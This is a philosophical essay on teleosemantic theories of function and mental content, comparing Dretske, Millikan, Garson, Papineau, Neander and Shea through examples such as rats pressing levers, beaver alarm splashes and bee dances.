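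Larry Wright discussed an artifact that also acquired its use by accident. A ripple in a factory's conveyor belt happens to sort good transistors from bad ones, so the factory keeps it. In "Functions", Wright treated sorting as the ripple's function, but he conceded in a note that this was a mistake because the ripple did not get there by sorting anything. He preferred to call the ripple a derivative case, because people with a reason to keep it could also have had a reason to build it in. He thought the case had no close parallel among natural functions.

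The mutations that natural selection preserves are more like the ripple than Wright allowed, because both arise by accident and can persist because of what they do. If functions depend on why something has *stayed*, the ripple acquires one when somebody decides to keep it for sorting. Before anyone notices what it does, it functions as a sorter without having sorting as its function. Hundertmark and colleagues similarly suggest that people can give artifacts functions by selecting them for a purpose.

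But this function depends on someone's intentions, and the ripple is not a copy of anything. Suppose the belt wears out and the factory orders new belts with the same ripple because the old one sorted transistors well. The new ripples are copies, and they exist because of what the original did, so they meet Millikan's definition. If one comes out too shallow to sort anything, it is still for sorting transistors, and it is defective.

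## Can learning give a part a function within one lifetime?

The factory's new belts are for sorting transistors because they are copies of a belt that sorted well. Most human thoughts and skills have no such ancestry. Our distant ancestors did not have more children because they could recognize microwave ovens or celebrities, and they had no use for a concept of democracy. If all functions come from natural selection, a theory that bases content on functions might work for a frog catching flies but fail for a person reading a newspaper. Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that critics have raised this *problem of novel contents* since the early debates about teleosemantics.

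The usual reply is that other processes besides natural selection also preserve things because of what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a process can be much shorter than evolution, so long as it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Learning is the obvious candidate, but Dretske, Millikan, Garson and Nicholas Shea disagree about how it produces functions.

A rat is in a laboratory box with a lamp and a lever. Pressing the lever delivers a food pellet only when the lamp is lit. After practice, the rat presses mainly when the lamp is lit. The lamp sets off a brain state, L, and training has created a connection by which L makes the rat press. No earlier rat passed this connection on, and no genotype spread because of it, so neither Neander's definition nor the main part of Millikan's gives it a function directly.

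### Recruitment by reward

Before training, L already occurred when the lamp was lit, because the rat could see, but it had no particular effect on pressing. In Dretske's terms, L *indicated* that the lamp was lit, meaning that in the conditions of the box L occurred only if it was. When the rat happened to press the lever during L, food followed, and the reward strengthened the connection between L and pressing. If L had occurred at random, pressing during L would have brought no more food than pressing at other times, and the rat would not have learned to rely on L. L therefore came to control pressing because of what it indicated. Dretske called this *recruitment* and held that it gives L the function of indicating that the lamp is lit. He based his definition of content on this function.

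Whether one thing indicates another can depend on local circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Dretske's example of a neighborhood where only visitors ring doorbells, so a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them too, and a ring would no longer indicate a visitor. L can likewise stop indicating the lamp after training. If a camera flash sets off L, L has failed to do what reward recruited it to do.

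In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. When a room cools, the thermostat turns on the furnace. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*, which explains only why the furnace came on at that moment. The electrician's wiring of the thermostat to the furnace is the *structuring cause*, which explains why cold turns on the furnace instead of opening the garage door. In the rat's case, the lighting of the lamp triggers the pressing. The structuring cause is what happened in training, when L indicated the lamp and pressing during L brought food.

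This distinction shows how past events can matter to present behavior without acting on it directly. The pellets the rat received last month helped build the connection that moves its paw today.

Learning also avoids a difficulty that evolution raises. If Sober's Negative View is right, selection among a rat's ancestors does not explain why this particular rat has an inborn reflex. But the rat's learning history does explain why it presses the lever. The same animal entered the box untrained, and without the pellets it would not have learned to press.

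Dretske at first gave learning an even larger role, proposing in 1986 that only a creature able to learn could have states with determinate content. That seems too strict, since it would exclude perceptual states that animals have from birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that by 1988 he required learning only for the kind of content that can explain behavior.

Fodor argued that Dretske's definition of indication was too strict. Under that definition, L indicates that the lamp is lit only if, given the background conditions, the probability that the lamp is lit when L occurs is exactly 1. If a glint of sunlight set off L even once during training, then L did not indicate that the lamp was lit, and reward could not have recruited L for indicating it. Dretske could add the absence of glints to the background conditions, but he would need a way to choose those conditions that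 doesn't depend on whether L is correct in them. A simpler definition would require only that the lamp be much more likely to be lit when L occurs. This would fit conditioning better, since animals do learn from imperfect cues, but Dretske argued against loosening the definition.

His account is also hard to extend to learning that involves no reward for any particular movement, such as learning who a celebrity is by glancing at a magazine.

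### Functions from a learning mechanism

Millikan's answer covers learning without reward, because it relies on the function of whatever mechanism does the learning. The idea is easiest to see in an animal that changes its appearance. Millikan uses a chameleon, but an octopus is a safer example because, as Roloff acknowledges, chameleons may change color partly or mainly to signal to one another.

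When an octopus settles on the seabed, it changes its skin to match. The system that controls its skin has what Millikan calls a *relational proper function*, a function to produce something that stands in a certain relation to something else. Its function is to produce a pattern that matches whatever the octopus is resting on. It has this function in the ordinary way, because earlier systems of the type produced matching patterns and so kept the octopus's ancestors from being eaten.

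Now suppose the octopus settles on dark gravel scattered with pieces of white crockery. In this spot, the system has the *adapted proper function* of producing a dark pattern with sharp white patches, though perhaps no octopus has ever worn one before. The pattern itself is not a copy of anything, but it has a *derived proper function*, which is to hide the octopus. The rat's connection gets its function in the same way:

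| | Octopus | Rat |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved mechanism | The system that controls the skin | The system that learns from reward |
| Relational function | To match the seabed | To form connections that repeat whatever brought a reward |
| Present circumstances | Dark gravel and white crockery | Pressing brings food while the lamp is lit |
| Adapted function | To make a dark pattern with white patches | To connect L to pressing |
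| New product | The pattern | The connection |
| Product's derived function | To hide the octopus | To make the rat press when the lamp is lit, and so get food |

A product acquires only those functions of the mechanism that made it which the mechanism performs *by* making the product. A duck's feathers keep it warm and afloat but, as Roloff says, they do neither by doing the other. If an octopus's skin system also has the function of threatening rivals, a camouflage pattern it makes does not acquire that function as a result.

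A product can fail to perform its derived function. In murky water, an octopus may produce a pattern that makes it conspicuous, but the pattern is still for hiding it. Millikan emphasizes that mechanisms sometimes work in poor conditions and so produce things that cannot do what they are for. She treats beliefs as products of such mechanisms, so her account allows a belief-forming mechanism to produce false beliefs.

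Garson finds this approach cumbersome because it first denies functions to things that are not copies, then grants them functions through a separate provision. Capraru similarly complains that Millikan has two kinds of function and no single account of both. Roloff answers that adapted and derived functions only redescribe relational ones. Cameras are for taking pictures of whatever is in front of them, so a camera facing a bridge is supposed to take a picture of the bridge, and we don't need a second theory of cameras to say so. This reply is convincing because any theory that bases functions on selection has to allow for mechanisms whose job is to match or track something. Even Garson's own theory will therefore have derived functions.

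Garson also objects that derived functions don't extend far enough. A honeybee's waggle dance tells other bees where to find nectar. A bee that has found nectar somewhere new can vary the dance to send the others there, but it can never tell them about communism. Roloff replies that this is a limitation of bees. Human beings may have a mechanism for forming a concept of whatever they have just encountered, so that the new concept can collect information about that thing. When someone first hears about democracy, the mechanism would produce a concept whose function is to collect information about democracies.

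Millikan's definitions allow such a flexible mechanism, but its flexibility makes it unclear what a new concept is supposed to collect information about. Suppose a child first hears the word "democracy" in a radio report about an election. Her new concept might be for collecting information about the word, the voice, the election or the form of government. The octopus and rat cases are clearer because there is only one seabed under an octopus, and food singles out which of the rat's many movements mattered. A very general learning mechanism does less to narrow the options. Shea makes a similar point about conditioning in which an animal merely comes to associate two stimuli. If the function of that mechanism is to track something useful that goes with the animal's inputs, this does little to settle what any one association is for. The idea of derived functions shows that new functions are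 possible, but in such cases it doesn't settle which ones a new concept has.

### Outlasting without reproducing

The mechanism's function matters less if the products of learning go through selection themselves. Garson argues that they do in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*. On his theory, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Differential retention, also called differential persistence, means that some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do, even if none of them reproduces. For example, some neurons last longer than others, although neurons do not have offspring.

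Garson's main evidence comes from brain development. A young brain forms many more synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, than it keeps. In *Function, persistence, and selection*, Bourrat (2021) summarizes Garson's account of this process, in which synapses that are active often enough survive, inactive ones disappear, and activity at some synapses can eliminate others.

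Experiments on kittens show why neuroscientists describe this as competition. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one of a kitten's eyes closed for its first few months. Afterwards, nearly all the cells they tested in its visual cortex responded only to the other eye. When they closed both eyes instead, most of the cells still responded to visual stimuli later. The closed eye therefore seems to lose its connections largely because the open eye's connections displace them, and not through disuse alone. On Garson's theory, a synapse that survived by carrying signals from the open eye has the function of carrying those signals, although it is not a copy of an earlier synapse.

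The evidence from kittens is about early development. What the rat learns probably depends more on strengthening and weakening existing synapses than on eliminating them. A synapse that becomes stronger has changed, which is not the same as outlasting a rival. (A similar question arises about gradient descent, which trains artificial neural networks by adjusting the strength of their connections.)

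Garson can answer by applying his theory to behavior instead of synapses. In his example, an infant tries different cries and keeps the most piercing one because it brings her father more reliably. Similarly, the rat at first sniffs, grooms and presses when the lamp comes on. It keeps pressing because pressing brings food, so the function of pressing is to get food.

Garson's main argument is that the copying requirement is arbitrary. Philosophers accept selection as a source of functions because it explains why a part is there and how the part can fail to do its job. Differential persistence explains both, so it should count too.

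### Rocks on a beach

Justine Kingsbury's example of rocks on a beach makes the requirement look less arbitrary. Waves wear away soft rocks faster than hard ones. Suppose there are 1,000 of each, and every century the waves destroy 5% of the soft rocks but only 1% of the hard ones. After 100 centuries, about 366 hard rocks and 6 soft ones remain, so the proportion of hard rocks rises from 50% to 98%. Each century multiplies the odds that a rock is hard by about 1.04, much as each generation multiplied the odds that a zebra is striped by 1.05. But nobody thinks that hardness is *for* resisting erosion, or that a hard rock has malfunctioned if it crumbles.

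Garson first replied that selection takes place only in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. One rock on a beach does not affect how fast another erodes. Neander then suggested a counterexample to him, a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson answered that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbors, whereas members of a population affect many others. Other critics imagined rocks that collide freely in a tumbler or while rolling down a mountain. In 2024, Garson agreed that his restriction did not exclude these cases.

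He based a better one on Peter Schulte's proposal that members of a population must compete. Two hungry mice running for the same pellet compete because the same act improves the faster mouse's chances and harms the other's. A mouse that falls off a ledge and lands on another harms it without competing. Rocks do not compete either, because a hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing and loses a little of itself.

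Garson thought Schulte's test was still too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking there harms others while doing something that benefits itself, but it isn't competing with them. He concluded that the use of a common resource is what matters. In his 2024 definition, a population consists of individuals of the same type that use common resources and, by doing so, affect one another's ability to use them, and therefore one another's chances of lasting, surviving or reproducing. The effect can be helpful, as when animals work together to drive intruders from a water hole. Rocks in a tumbler do not use any resource, so their hardness has no function.

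Developing neurons fit this definition well. Many die, and those that survive tend to be the ones that obtain enough of the growth factors released by the cells they connect to. The rat's behaviors fit less naturally. Pressing and grooming compete for the rat's time and the use of its paws, but it is a stretch to describe two habits as individuals using a resource. Roloff thinks the hardest part of defending functions based on persistence is showing that the selection takes place within a definite population.

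Bourrat wrote before the 2024 definition, but much of his criticism still applies. Biologists define "population" in several ways, and many of their simplest models of natural selection leave out interactions between individuals. He cites the biologist Richard Lewontin's example of two strains of bacteria growing in a broth with more food than they can use. One strain divides faster and becomes more common. Lewontin counted this as natural selection, although neither strain affects the other.

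Garson answers that a population defined only by place, such as the wolves of Idaho, depends on where an investigator chooses to draw the boundary. Functions should not depend on such choices, especially if they are to explain minds. This is a good reason to care about how individuals affect one another, but it doesn't solve the problem of the bacteria. Because the bacteria have more food than they need, they don't affect one another's ability to feed, so under the 2024 definition they are not a population. Whatever made one strain divide faster would then have no function, though the traditional theory would give it one. Since Garson says his theory recognizes every function that the traditional theory does, he has to give up either that claim or part of his definition.

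Bourrat's own solution is to accept that the hardness of rocks has a function but call it uninteresting. Without reproduction, improvements cannot build on one another. As stripes spread, there were more striped zebras in which a later mutation could produce an improvement. On the beach, the *proportion* of hard rocks rose, but their number fell from 1,000 to 366. Bourrat suggests measuring how much adaptation selection has produced and treating function as a matter of degree, so that a heart would have a great deal of function and a rock hardly any.

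Garson objects that biologists do not treat rocks as able to malfunction, and that a definition of what biologists call functions should respect this. Bourrat's proposal is also awkward for learning, because synapses and habits persist without multiplying and so would tend to score low as well. If content depends on function, a concept of democracy might then represent democracy only weakly. Bourrat allows that representation might come in degrees, but this would be a poor solution to the problem of novel contents.

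Restoring Millikan's copying requirement would exclude the rocks, but not every similar case. Garson cites the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner's example of a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into one of its gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so they come to outnumber rough ones. They are copies, and there are more of them because of what earlier smooth bearings did, but their smoothness does not seem to be for falling into gaps. Godfrey-Smith's requirement that a trait belong to a larger system and contribute to its fitness would exclude both the bearings and the rocks, while still allowing a synapse that helps an animal survive to have a function.

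### Three ways to stabilize an outcome

Shea lists the processes that can give something a function instead of seeking a single definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires that a system produce an outcome *robustly*, which means in response to different inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the organism's survival must also have *stabilized* the outcome, so that producing it in the past helps explain why the system produces it now. He treats deliberate design as an alternative to these three processes.

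The trained rat meets these requirements. It can reach the lever from any corner of the box, by sight or by touch, so it gets food robustly. Feedback has stabilized this outcome, because earlier pellets made the rat more likely to press. If the pellets are its main food, they have also kept it alive to press again.

Survival can stabilize behavior even without learning. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It is alive to avoid poison now partly because it avoided poison earlier in its life. But survival is less selective than learning, because it preserves everything an organism tends to do, including what is useless, while a reward strengthens the behavior that led to it.

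Rocks and Boorse's leaking hose are no problem for Shea, because they neither learn nor count as organisms. But a list that simply includes the right processes may look arbitrary. Shea's defense is that in animals, robust outcomes, a stabilizing history and complex inner mechanisms tend to occur together, and that where they do, it is useful to explain behavior by what inner states represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics find his conditions for representation too weak, while others doubt that they mark an important difference. Still, Garson's repeated revisions suggest that it is hard to write one definition that covers these processes but excludes rocks.

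### When the lever delivers cocaine

Getting food is good for the rat, so all four accounts agree that its new connection is doing what it should. They disagree when pressing the lever injects cocaine instead. Rats readily learn to press for cocaine, and with unlimited access they may neglect their food.

Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, use the example of addictive drugs to argue that Millikan's theory misses some functions. A rewarding outcome normally triggers the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger that strengthens the synapses that led to the outcome. Drugs such as alcohol, nicotine and amphetamines raise dopamine levels whether or not anything rewarding has happened. Garson and Papineau argue that the synapses these drugs strengthen have the function of getting the animal to seek the drug, because doing so is what preserved them. They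 deny that this function derives from the evolved learning system, since that system is not working normally.

Roloff replies that a product of an evolved mechanism can have a derived function even if the mechanism did not make it in an entirely normal way. Otherwise, false beliefs would have no functions either. The learning system strengthens synapses in response to dopamine, as it always has. The dopamine comes from an abnormal source, but the system is no more broken than healthy lungs are under water.

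If the cocaine connection gets its function the way the food connection did, its function is to make the rat press and thereby get something it needs. On Millikan's account it fails, because it makes the rat press but gets the rat nothing it needs. On Garson's it succeeds, because it persisted by getting cocaine and still gets cocaine. It also succeeds under Shea's condition about learning, since feedback can stabilize an outcome that does the animal no good, although the condition about survival does not apply. For Dretske, L's function is to indicate that the lamp is lit, and it does that as well for cocaine as for food.

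Garson accepts that the brain's reward system can therefore have conflicting functions. It evolved to pursue things like food and sex, and in an addicted animal it may also have acquired the function of pursuing cocaine instead of them. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg objects that his theory allows such conflicts. Garson replies that the traditional theory allows them too, because selection among groups can oppose selection among individuals. Sexual aggression in male water striders, for example, may benefit the individual while harming the group. Godfrey-Smith's requirement would prevent the conflict in the rat, because a connection that makes the rat neglect food does not contribute to its fitness. But anyone who adopted that requirement to exclude rocks would also have to give up the function that Garson and Papineau assign to drug-seeking.

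The history of this connection favors Garson and Shea. Useful rewards in the past explain why rats have a learning system, but this rat has this connection because it led to cocaine. Millikan's account better explains why addiction seems to involve something going wrong. Roloff sees no reason why one connection could not have both functions. If it does, the same press of the lever succeeds by one function and fails by the other, and anyone who bases content on functions has to say which one determines it.

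## How do functions give inner states something to represent?

The connection that makes a rat press for cocaine may have two functions, but having a function does not make something a representation. Kidneys have the function of filtering blood, but they don't represent it. A theory of content has to explain which functions give a state something to represent, and how to work out what the state represents.

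Many scientists use a simpler definition, in which a state of a brain or a neural network is a representation if it carries information about something. This requires only that the two be statistically related. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, explain that information alone does not account for errors or settle what a state represents. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the incoming image will at first reach to the left for things on the right. Yet the states of that person's visual system carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so the information alone does not explain why the person is wrong. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and their activity carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a detail of texture all at once, so the information does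 not settle which of these the activity represents.

Teleosemantic theorists use functions to choose among the things an inner state might represent. Dretske and Neander look mainly at what the state responds to. Millikan and Papineau look at what has to be true for the state's use to succeed, and Nicholas Shea combines the two approaches.

### What a state is supposed to indicate

Dretske's definition of content has two parts:

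- A state R *indicates* a condition C if, given certain background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is exactly 1.
- R *represents* C if learning or selection recruited states of type R for indicating C and for causing some bodily movement.

An error is an occurrence of R without C, as when a camera flash sets off the rat's state L.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dretske stated the idea for whole systems in 1995. Part of the visual system might have the function of indicating how lines tilt in one region of the visual field by entering a different state for each angle. Each state would then represent one angle. If the system entered the state for vertical when a line leaned by 20 degrees, it would misrepresent the line.

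Even one mistake during training would keep L from getting its function, so Dretske needs a period of recruitment without errors, followed by a period in which errors are possible. Laboratory training might fit this pattern, but inborn perceptual states fit it badly, because natural selection goes on maintaining useful traits. If recruitment never stops, these states can be wrong only in surroundings that play no part in recruitment. However, animals also make mistakes in familiar surroundings.

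### A false alarm among beavers

Millikan's definition does not require a reliable signal. She distinguishes the *producer* of a representation, the mechanism that makes it, from its *consumer*, the mechanism that uses it. In her best-known example, a beaver slaps its tail on the water when it notices a threat, and nearby beavers hear the splash and dive for cover. The producer is the beaver that slaps, or the mechanism that causes the slap, and the consumers are the beavers that hear it, or the mechanisms that make them dive.

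We can work out the content of the splash in three steps:

1. The consumers' function is to get beavers away from danger, because that is what diving did for their ancestors.
2. Diving at a splash did this only when there was danger nearby. At other times, it merely interrupted a meal.
3. Danger nearby is therefore a condition for the consumers to do their work in the Normal way, meaning the way that explains why selection favored them. That condition is the content of the splash.

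Beavers also needed oxygen to get away, but the splash does not represent oxygen. Ryder and colleagues explain that the time and place of splashes vary with the time and place of danger, not with anything to do with oxygen. Millikan calls such a correspondence a *mapping rule*. Such a rule is easier to see in honeybees, whose dances vary in direction and length with the location of the nectar. In an example from Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), two seconds of vertical waggling corresponds to nectar 400 meters away in the direction of the sun.

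On Millikan's definition, R represents C if R had to correspond to C, under a mapping rule, for R's consumers to perform their functions in the Normal way. R is in error if it corresponds to nothing under that rule. If a beaver slaps its tail at a drifting log, the splash still represents danger, but falsely, even if nothing is wrong with the beaver's eyes or tail.

Most alarms can even be false. Suppose each dive uses up 1 unit of a beaver's food, while a dive away from real danger saves it the equivalent of 100. If only one splash in twenty coincides with danger, twenty dives use up 20 units and save 100, so selection favors diving even though 95% of splashes are false alarms. By Dretske's definition, such a splash would not indicate danger.

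Being true is also different from being useful on a particular occasion. A beaver that hears a true splash may still be too far from the water to escape a wolf. Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, describes bees that follow a false dance and still find nectar, because a strong east wind blows them to where it lies, west of the indicated spot. The dance is still false, because earlier bees did not generally reach nectar by being blown to it.

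The splash represents that there is danger, and it also has the function of making other beavers take cover. Millikan named signals that both describe and direct "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal. Human minds mostly divide the two jobs between beliefs, which describe, and desires, which direct.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan held in 1989 that how an organism produces its representations is irrelevant to their content. In the reply to Christopher Peacocke, Millikan gives the producer a larger role. Producer and consumer evolved to cooperate, so the producer's function is to make representations that fit the rule the consumer relies on. It can have this function only if earlier producers had a systematic way of making them that sometimes worked. The addition is sensible because without it, any condition that happened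 to help a consumer could become part of the content.

### Food in the fridge

Beavers respond to a tail splash in one standard way, but a belief can lead to almost any action, depending on what the believer wants. Papineau therefore begins with desires. On his theory, a desire represents the effect that led some selection process to favor desires of that type. A belief represents the condition that must hold for the action it prompts to satisfy the desire behind that action.

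In Papineau's example, someone wants food. Selection favored this desire because it got people to obtain food, so its content is *that we have food*. The desire and a certain belief together send the person to the fridge. Going there will satisfy the desire only if there is food in the fridge, so that is what the belief represents. If a roommate has eaten everything, the belief is false and the desire goes unsatisfied.

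The example leaves out the person's other beliefs, such as the belief that the kitchen is downstairs. The trip will also fail if that belief is wrong. To give each belief its own content, the theory has to compare many actions in which the same belief combines with different desires and different other beliefs. The belief about the fridge might also lead someone to offer a guest a sandwich or to skip the supermarket, and all these actions depend on there being food in the fridge.

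Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, extends the scheme to creatures without desires. Suppose a state makes its consumer behave in a certain way, and the consumer's function is to achieve some end. The state then represents the condition under which that behavior will achieve that end. Vervet monkeys, for example, look up when they hear one of their alarm calls. Looking up helps a monkey survive if an eagle is coming, so the call represents an eagle, even if clouds and airplanes set it off more often than eagles do.

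Papineau considers the objection that evolution selects for success, not truth. In one kind of case, a false belief leads to success by luck. For example, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. Its thirst-quenching mechanism has achieved its end, but the belief has not done its own job of fitting the monkey's behavior to the presence of water in the stream. Papineau compares this to an insect that survives even though its camouflage fails to hide it, because the camouflage delights a child whose laughter scares off a bird.

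The harder case is a belief that is useful *because* it is false. Perhaps people are more enterprising if they overrate their social standing, and selection favored the flattering belief for that reason. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions, to raise self-esteem and to guide behavior toward whatever the person currently wants, and that only the second fixes its content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest for a $100 prize, confident of being popular, will win the money only if the belief is true.

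This reply needs a reason to prefer the second function. The best reason is that beliefs in general have this function, while few of them boost anyone's morale. The reply also suggests that if the rat has acquired a desire for cocaine, the state that guides its pressing is correct when pressing will deliver cocaine, even if cocaine is bad for the rat.

### What perception responds to

Millikan and Papineau both argued that functions cannot connect a representation with its causes. They reasoned that a function is an effect that selection favored, so it concerns what a state does, not what causes it. Neander replied in 2012 that responding to something is also something a system does. A visual system responds to red if red causes it to change in a certain way, and selection can favor the system for changing that way when red is present. Neander called this kind of function a *response function*.

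According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander proposed that a perceptual state R represents C, and not some nearer cause such as the light coming from C, if two conditions hold:

- Selection favored the system for producing R in response to C.
- If selection also favored the system for producing R in response to the nearer cause, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way around.

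When someone looks at a tomato, light reflected from its surface stimulates the retina, and the visual system enters a state we can call RED. The system responds to the tomato's color by responding to the light, not the other way around. RED therefore represents the red of the surface.

A RED state is an error when the thing in view is not red. This can happen because of color blindness, unusual light, or an illusion in which a neighboring color changes how a gray patch looks. Unlike Dretske's account, Neander's does not require a period without errors, because selection can favor a tendency to respond to red even if other things sometimes produce the same state.

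The definition excludes whatever a system cannot detect, since selection cannot have favored a response that never occurred. Neander and Millikan therefore disagree about animals that benefit from something they cannot detect, such as a frog that sees a moving speck and gets a meal.

Ryder and colleagues report an objection from Millikan about accidental truth. Someone infers from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and happens to be right. The belief is as useful as it would be if Dennett's presence had prompted it. Millikan concludes that selection favored mechanisms for producing true representations, regardless of how they did so.

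Neander's proposal can accommodate the accident. Her theory is about perception, not belief, but a similar accident could happen in perception if a blow to the head caused RED in someone facing a tomato. RED would still represent red, and red would be present, so the state would be correct by luck. The function settles the content of the type but leaves open how any one token comes to be true. It is hard to see how eyes could have produced true representations often enough for selection to favor them without responding to things.

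### Success without a separate consumer

Consumers are easy to identify among beavers but much harder to identify inside a brain. Shea points out that brain areas send signals forward, backward and sideways, and that behavior usually depends on several representations at once. There may be no single part that takes in a representation and turns it into behavior. Godfrey-Smith raised a similar doubt about the internal maps of rats. One computational model of these maps has no map-reader separate from the map. Millikan accepts that producers and consumers can share parts. This removes any contradiction but makes it less clear whose success is supposed to fix the content.

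Shea begins with the success of the whole system. Reaching food is an outcome that a trained rat achieves robustly and that learning has stabilized, and Shea calls the production of such an outcome a *task function*. A state inside the rat represents C if its relation to C directly explains how the rat's internal processing performs a task function. The relation can take either of two forms:

- The state may carry information about C, in the sense that it makes C more probable.
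- A set of states may have a structure that matches a structure in the world. Cells in a rat's hippocampus, for example, are active when the rat is in particular places. Relations among the cells correspond to relations among the places, and the rat can use them to plan a route.

If the cells for the wrong place become active, the rat misrepresents where it is, sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food.

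Dretske required a correlation to have probability 1, whereas Shea requires it to explain the animal's success. The strongest correlation is often the wrong one. A belief that there is milk in the fridge makes it more likely that the believer has been thinking about food than that there is any milk, though the belief is about the milk. A weak correlation can matter more, such as one that only slightly raises the chance that a predator is near, if it explains the animal's success.

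The same condition keeps us from finding representations everywhere. Saying that a rifle's firing pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger would add nothing to a description of how the parts push one another. Shea thinks content is useful for explaining how a system succeeds in its surroundings, not merely how its parts move.

The trade-off is a narrower theory. Shea tries to explain only the simpler representations that psychologists and neuroscientists attribute to brains, such as those in the rat's hippocampus. He leaves for later conscious experiences, desires and beliefs, such as the belief that there is food in the fridge.

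### Unicorns, tomorrow and a dance with carrots

Our ancestors encountered food, water and red things, but never unicorns. So no state has ever indicated a unicorn, no consumer has needed one to be there, and none has caused a perception. Tomorrow raises a different problem, because it has not happened yet and cannot cause today's thoughts about it. Democracy exists and has effects, but it is too recent for natural selection to have given anyone a concept of it.

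The problem of how a thought can be about something that doesn't exist, such as a unicorn, is older than teleosemantics. Roderick Chisholm argued in 1957 that being about something cannot be a physical relation. The sun can shine on a garden only if both exist, but a child can love Santa Claus, who does not exist. If Chisholm was right, no biological theory of representation could succeed.

Papineau's theory has particular trouble with novel thoughts because it assigns content to whole beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns and two half cabbages for breasts. Probably nobody has ever wanted this. If someone now forms the desire to prove Papineau wrong, it has no history of selection, so on his theory it would seem to have no content.

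Some familiar desires are also hard to explain in terms of functions. A desire for rain tomorrow cannot help bring rain, and a desire to be immortal cannot make anyone immortal. A desire to smoke does lead to smoking, but natural selection did not favor the desire for that effect.

Papineau can reply that once some desires and beliefs have content, the concepts in them do too, and people can combine these concepts in new ways. But he then has to explain why the desire to blow up a plane with explosives in a shoe gets its content from its parts, while the belief about the fridge gets its content as a whole.

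### Building complex contents from simple ones

The modest reply is that functions directly fix only the simplest contents, such as those of perception, and the mind builds the others from them. Dretske hoped for something like this in 1986. A thought about unicorns would then involve concepts of horses, horns and foreheads, all of which exist. Chisholm's argument fails on this view, because the thinker is related to horses and horns and need not be related to a unicorn. The carrot dance is no problem either, as long as each concept in the desire has a suitable history or is built from concepts that do.

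The idea that concepts combine into thoughts is much less controversial than the idea that concepts are built out of other concepts. The first is hard to do without, because "Rover attacked Fluff" and "Fluff attacked Rover" contain the same concepts and differ in how they are put together. As for the second, BACHELOR may consist of MALE, ADULT and NOT MARRIED, but few concepts have such neat definitions. People can also think about things that they describe wrongly. Someone who believes that whales are fish still has thoughts about whales, so a theory should not make FISH part of what fixes the content of WHALE.

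Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that anyone who thinks some concepts are built from simpler ones must choose between two bad options. One is to defend a principled distinction between truths of meaning, such as that bachelors are unmarried, and truths of fact, such as that bachelors are often untidy. The other is to let the content of each concept depend on all of a person's beliefs. They rejected both and concluded that virtually no concept we express in a single word is made of simpler ones. DEMOCRACY would then be a simple concept, and functions have to explain simple concepts directly.

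Some psychologists reject this argument and think that children do progress from simple concepts to sophisticated ones. But anyone who gives the modest reply has to explain how children do this. The reply works well for the concept of a unicorn but much less well for the concept of democracy, since nobody has said which perceptual concepts would combine to form it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, who defends a modest theory, expects teleosemantics to face "appalling difficulties" with human beliefs and desires.

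### Old rules for new thoughts

Millikan's more ambitious reply is that even a sophisticated thought can get its content from functions. An octopus's skin system can make a pattern no octopus has worn before and still do what earlier systems did, which is to match the seabed.

Mapping rules work the same way. If a bee finds nectar where no bee has found it before, it may perform a dance that no bee has performed. The dance still represents that spot, because the rule that connected earlier dances with nectar also covers this one. Ryder and colleagues report Shea's point that extending a rule this way requires real similarities among the signals. A code that paired dances with places at random could serve the bees just as well for the places it included, but it would give a new dance no content. Millikan agrees that the relations must be real.

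Peacocke objected that Millikan's theory gives beliefs too little content. A belief that all stars contain hydrogen covers stars too distant to ever affect the believer. The belief seems to need only true detectable consequences to be useful, so on Millikan's theory it would represent only those consequences.

Millikan answers that a rule must cover most of the past successes of beliefs of that kind, and that belief-forming mechanisms must have had some way of following it. No mechanism could sort a belief's consequences by whether they would later affect the thinker. Most general beliefs also concern small groups, such as the belief that all the cookies are gone. Every member of such a group matters, since a single remaining cookie makes the belief false and the believer may miss out on it. The rule established by these cases also applies to beliefs about all the stars. Similarly, beliefs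 about the past were useful for matters such as where someone put the glue yesterday, and the rule extends to beliefs about ancient history.

This view can account for beliefs about the future, because a representation does not have to be an effect of what it represents. Someone who expects rain tomorrow and brings in the firewood benefits from the belief only if it rains. The belief and the rain may both result from today's weather, without either causing the other.

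Concepts of things that never existed, such as UNICORN, are harder to explain. Millikan allows that a belief's truth condition may be impossible to meet, so a belief that there is a unicorn in the garden can be false in the way that a bee's dance for an empty meadow is false. But the direction and length of the dance have a history of corresponding to real places, while UNICORN has never corresponded to anything. UNICORN refers to nothing, but that doesn't settle what it represents, because PHLOGISTON, the concept of a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, also refers to nothing, and a thought about unicorns is not a thought about phlogiston. It seems better to explain UNICORN as a concept built from simpler ones.

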